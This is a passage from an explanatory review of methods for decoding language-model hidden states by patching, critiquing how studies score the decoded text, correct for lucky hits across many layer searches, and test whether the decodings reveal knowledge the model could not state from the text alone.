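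### Scoring each word of the output

These controls apply to an output as a whole, but the vector may account for only part of a sentence. In the Mount Everest example of Chen and colleagues, a vector decodes to "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", and the question is whether it encoded all of this or only the mountain. Their relevancy score measures how much the vector changes the probability of each output token:

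relevancy(tᵢ) = P(tᵢ | I, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁, h) − P(tᵢ | I, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

Here I is the target prompt, h is the patched vector, and t₁ to tᵢ₋₁ are the output tokens before tᵢ. The first probability comes from the patched run, and the second comes from running the same prompt with its original placeholder. Both runs receive the same preceding output, so only the vector differs. The scores take little compute, since one pass over the finished text with the patch and one without it give all the probabilities.

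With invented probabilities, the example might look like this:

| Token | With the vector | Without it | Relevancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| Everest | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| popular | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| tourist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The vector is responsible for "Mount Everest", and the model would have written the rest after those two words anyway.

A low score doesn't prove the vector lacks the information. "Everest" loses some of its score because it often follows "Mount", and "York" could lose nearly all of its score after "New". The score also understates changes in rare tokens. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 is a hundredfold increase but gives a relevancy of only 0.0099, so the ratio of the two probabilities is worth checking too.

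A high score shows that the vector caused a word, but the word may still be wrong. The event-handler feature that decoded to "a small hill" would probably get a high score for "hill", because the model is unlikely to produce that word from the unpatched prompt. Subtracting the word's probability in a run with an unrelated vector, instead of in the unpatched run, would make the score stricter, because it would exclude words that any hidden state makes more likely.

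### One success in many attempts

Lucky answers become a much bigger problem when a scoring rule accepts any success in a search. Ghandeharioun and colleagues count an attribute as found if any target layer produces it, and a two-step answer as found if any pair of source and target layers does. If each attempt has a chance p of containing the answer by luck, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

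1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Attempts | p = 0.1% | p = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 40 (every target layer) | 4% | 33% |
| 1,600 (every pair of layers) | 80% | Almost 100% |

In a 40-layer model, guessing with a one-in-a-thousand success rate would count as solving about 80% of the questions. Patching solved 50% of the two-step questions.

That doesn't mean the 50% was luck, because neighbouring layer pairs often produce nearly the same text, so 1,600 attempts contain far fewer than 1,600 different guesses. If they were worth 100 independent attempts, the 80% would fall to about 10%. The chance per attempt is also unknown, and it must vary a lot between questions. A model is unlikely to name the right chief executive by chance, but it could easily guess the right capital or language. Most of the 46 two-step questions go from a food to an answer of that easier kind.

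The baselines had only one attempt per question. For the step-by-step baseline, Ghandeharioun and colleagues also let the model generate only 20 tokens after "Let's think step by step", which is hardly enough to write one step and reach the answer.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues call the experiment "a proof-of-concept". They point out that a patch with a layer pair chosen in advance needs only a fixed number of runs, while step-by-step prompting uses extra computation with every token. But the 50% comes from the full search, so it isn't the accuracy of such a patch. To measure that accuracy, a researcher would have to choose one pair using some of the questions and test it on the others.

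In the attribute experiment, the search covers only GPT-J's 28 target layers for each source layer, and its effect on accuracy depends on the task. The phase of a substance is normally solid, liquid or gas, so 28 attempts of up to 20 tokens each could find the right word most of the time with no information from the vector. The 92% accuracy on that task is therefore weak evidence that the vector supplied the answer. The 48% accuracy on chief executives is much stronger evidence, because the model could have produced so many other names.

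### 6,400 descriptions per question

*Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* used an even larger search for bridge entities, with 6,400 descriptions per question. Untrained patching found the bridge entity for 56.4% of the questions, and the adapter found it for 91%. If the descriptions were independent attempts, a 0.013% chance of success per description, or about one in 7,700, would be enough to reach 56.4%, and a chance of about 0.04% would be enough to reach 91%.

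The actual rates were much higher, at 0.38% and 4.26% of descriptions on the questions where both methods succeeded. So a typical success there probably didn't come from one lucky description. But these averages exclude the questions where only one method succeeded, and a few questions with very common bridge entities could have raised them.

The paper's heatmaps, which plot the detection rate by layer and token position, probably can't be used to estimate the rate of coincidences. Any mention of Plato at positions before the word "Republic" would be a coincidence, because nothing earlier in the question indicates that it is about him. But the researchers line up the questions at the first position where either method's detection rate exceeds 0.1%, and with 320 descriptions per position, a single hit is already 0.3%. They appear to have aligned each question separately, in which case the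 positions before the alignment point have no hits by definition.

Counting how often "Plato" appears in the descriptions for questions about other people would give that estimate. A second control would be to decode the title *The Republic* from a sentence that doesn't ask about its author. If "Plato" appears just as often in those descriptions, asking about the author made no difference.

### Choosing the best description without rewarding luck

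Searching over settings is reasonable if the researcher has a way to choose the best output and then tests that output again. For SAE features, the same paper uses two-phase scoring, which selects a description with one random seed and reports its score with another.

The correction can be large. If six identical descriptions each activate the feature 40% of the time, the best of their six scores on ten texts will average about 60%, but a fresh test of that description will average 40%. The researchers added the second phase partly because the simpler rule inflated the score of a baseline made of six copies of the same label.

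*Coverage*, the share of features for which at least one text produced an activation, still comes from the original search rather than two-phase scoring, because the researchers consider it much less sensitive to this kind of luck. That is doubtful for poor descriptions. If a description's texts activate the feature 2% of the time, ten texts have an 18% chance of at least one hit, and six such descriptions with ten texts each have a 70% chance. The hit rate, the average share of texts that activate the feature, is a safer measure.

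The results for topics also use the best of six descriptions, without a second test. The researchers explain that retrieval involves no random scoring, so repeating it would give the same result. But they pick the best description by checking which one ranks the correct topic highest, and someone decoding an unknown vector doesn't know the correct topic. The adapter's 82.9% from a single attempt is therefore a better guide to practical use than its 93.7% from six attempts.

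Even after rescoring, two scores in the same row may belong to different descriptions, because the researchers choose a description separately for generation scoring and for detection scoring. They list the ten features where these choices conflict most, five from each of two adapters. For one feature, the description "The assistant is referring to code examples in the conversation" had an F1 score of 0.95 for identifying activating texts, but none of the texts written to fit it activated the feature. Another description, about plots in the Python library matplotlib, had the opposite result. An adapter's two average scores therefore don't show how well any single description does on both tests.

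### Unusable answers

Low scores can also be misleading, because a model may read a vector correctly but fail to answer in the required form. In the TextWorld experiment, Chen and colleagues told the model to choose between two states. The smaller models more often gave an answer that was neither of the two.

If all those replies count as wrong, they lower the score of a smaller model even when it reads vectors just as well as a larger one. The last two columns show what each model would score in two imagined cases:

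| Model | Replies that ignored the options | Score if it guessed in the rest | Score if 75% of the rest were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 27.17% | 36% | 55% |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 17.68% | 41% | 62% |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 3.84% | 48% | 72% |

In the last column, the 70B model is 17 points ahead of the 7B model, although both read the vectors equally well. The 70B model would also score close to 50% by guessing, while the 7B model would score well below that.

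Removing the unusable replies made the three models about equally accurate, but it may also have skewed the results. A model may be more likely to ignore the options when the vector provides little information, in which case the remaining replies would come mostly from the easier vectors. Comparing the probabilities of the two options directly, instead of having the model write one, would avoid discarding any replies.

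Searching the output for the right word can also give credit to text that doesn't answer the prompt. Li and colleagues give an example in which the prompt begins "The company which developed" and the correct answer is Sony. The model continued with "4 Pro is a Sony exclusive". They count an output as correct if the answer appears in its first 20 tokens, so this one would pass even though it doesn't name a developer.

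### Could the model have answered from the text alone?

Even if a decoding passes all these checks and the right answer depends on the vector, the vector may have conveyed only what the source text was about, and the model may have supplied the answer from its own knowledge. Li and colleagues tested for this. They call information privileged if it is accessible by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model.

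Their first control removes the vector and gives the model the source text and the question as ordinary text. They ran it on the six kinds of fact from their test of prompt wording, in Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B, a model from the French company Mistral. The results are averages over the six tasks:

| What the model receives | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Source text and question, no vector | 0.64 | 0.68 |
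| Vectors from all positions, with a decoder fine-tuned on LatentQA | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| One vector, untrained patching, any target layer | 0.38 | 0.27 |

A method can therefore score high on these tasks using the text alone. Li and colleagues conclude that such datasets are poor tests of whether a method conveys privileged information.

The patched run doesn't contain the source text, so if the model still gives the right currency consistently for many countries, it must be getting the country from the vector. As with Spain and Madrid, this is evidence that the source model has recognised the country, but not of what it represents about that country.

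The scores for untrained patching are also less certain than reporting them to two decimals implies. When Li and colleagues reran the Llama test with updated code, the average rose from 0.38 to 0.49. They attribute this to non-determinism, since the original runs were done in parallel on separate GPUs and the new ones in sequence. But all six tasks improved, by 6 to 14 points, and random variation would normally lower some scores. A systematic difference between the two versions seems more likely. Both averages are below the 0.64 the model reached with the text alone.

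### Reconstructing the source text

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues checked whether the vectors contain enough of the source text to explain the decodings. They trained separate models on 8.8 million passages from MS MARCO, a collection of web text, to reconstruct a text from its hidden states at layer 15. They then gave Llama 3.1 8B the reconstructed text and the question, without any vector.

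From the vectors at all positions, the reconstruction was almost word for word. It scored 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlap between two texts. From a single vector, it usually kept the type of sentence and lost the names:

| What the original text mentions | What the reconstruction from one vector has instead |
|---|---|
| A US release date in May 2003 | A US release date in September 2003 |
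| A team's move to Pizza Hut Park | A move to the Emirates Stadium, in the same year |
| A sister of Percy and Eric Snow | A sister of two men called Swan |

Answering from reconstructions like these gave an average accuracy of about 0.31, while untrained patching from the same layer into a single target layer gave just under 0.10. So the vector contained considerably more information about the text than this patch could recover. With the search over target layers, patching averaged 0.38 across 15 source layers, but the search makes that figure hard to compare with the others.

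The reconstructed text was enough to match the average of the fine-tuned decoder, which receives all positions. This is consistent with the decoder in effect recovering the text and answering from it, but doesn't prove that it does.

### People who do not exist

To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues created PersonaQA, a dataset of invented people with a home country and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music. They fine-tuned the source model, but not the decoding model, on biographies and interviews of these people. If the decoding model names a person's favourite sport, that information should have come from the vector.

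There are three versions. In the first, the attributes fit the name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. The second shuffles the attributes, which makes him a Frenchman who likes skiing. The third invents everything, including a person called Gravos Brixuna, who comes from Veloria and plays zephyrball. These are the average accuracies over the six attributes for Llama 3.1 8B:

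| Version | Text alone | Untrained patching | Fine-tuned decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes fit the name | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Shuffled attributes | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Everything invented | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Accuracy dropped sharply when the name no longer indicated the answer. Even when the vectors came from the source model that had learned the shuffled facts, the decoding model's answers matched the original attributes more often than the shuffled ones. The decoding model apparently identified the name and predicted attributes typical of someone with that name.

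Untrained patching does best on the shuffled version, probably because it gets an attempt at every target layer. Most of its score comes from sports (0.24) and board games (0.27), and Li and colleagues suspect that these attributes have few enough plausible answers for the method to find the right one by luck. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 target layers, so a 1% chance of guessing correctly at each layer would give about a 28% chance of at least one correct answer if the attempts were independent. The two methods that get only one attempt score below 0.1 on both attributes.

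The zeros in the last row are harder to interpret. To answer correctly, the decoding model has to write words like "zephyrball", which it has never seen, so it could fail even if the vector encoded the sport. The vector may also not encode the sport, because fine-tuning can teach the source model a fact without making it retrieve that fact whenever the name appears.

In a later test, Li and colleagues trained a linear probe on the source model's vectors, using 200 invented people and at most ten possible answers per attribute. The probe was right for only 18% to 38% of the people it hadn't seen in training, depending on the attribute. Guessing among ten equally common answers would be right for 10%. The vectors may therefore have contained little for any method to read.

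The clearest evidence comes from reversing the roles. Li and colleagues taught the decoding model about the invented people and took the vectors from a source model that knew nothing about them. A method that reports only what the source model knows should fail here. Compare the averages with those from the same test when both models had learned the facts:

| | Source model knows the people | Source model does not |
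|---|---|---|
| Untrained patching | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Fine-tuned decoder | 0.24 | 0.27 |

Removing the knowledge from the source model made no visible difference. Some of these answers may be lucky guesses from a short list, especially with the search over target layers, but answers that come from luck or from the decoding model's memory don't show what the source model knows.

Ordinary patching uses the same model for both runs, so the two never give different answers. That makes its answers more likely to match the source model's, but it also makes it impossible to tell from a correct answer which run supplied it. Li and colleagues suggest collecting questions that two models answer differently when given the same text. If the decoding model switches to the source model's answer when it receives the vector, the answer probably came from the vector.

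They tested question answering with 8B models, and don't claim that patching reveals nothing. Some evidence also points the other way. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B described its own hidden states better than the 70B model did. If descriptions depended only on the reader's general knowledge, the larger model should have been at least as good. But the 70B model had to read the vectors through a learned mapping, which may have lost some of their information.

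A model can also fail to describe a vector because it lacks the words or the knowledge, and *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* controls for this. The researchers had each Qwen 2.5 model describe topics without naming them, as in the party game Taboo, and scored these descriptions the same way as the decoded ones. The trained adapters scored lower than the Taboo descriptions at every size from 7B to 72B, though the gap narrowed in larger models. Untrained patching stayed below 2% at every size, even when any of the 100 closest topics counted as correct. The models could describe many of these topics when asked in words, so lack of knowledge can't explain most of those failures.
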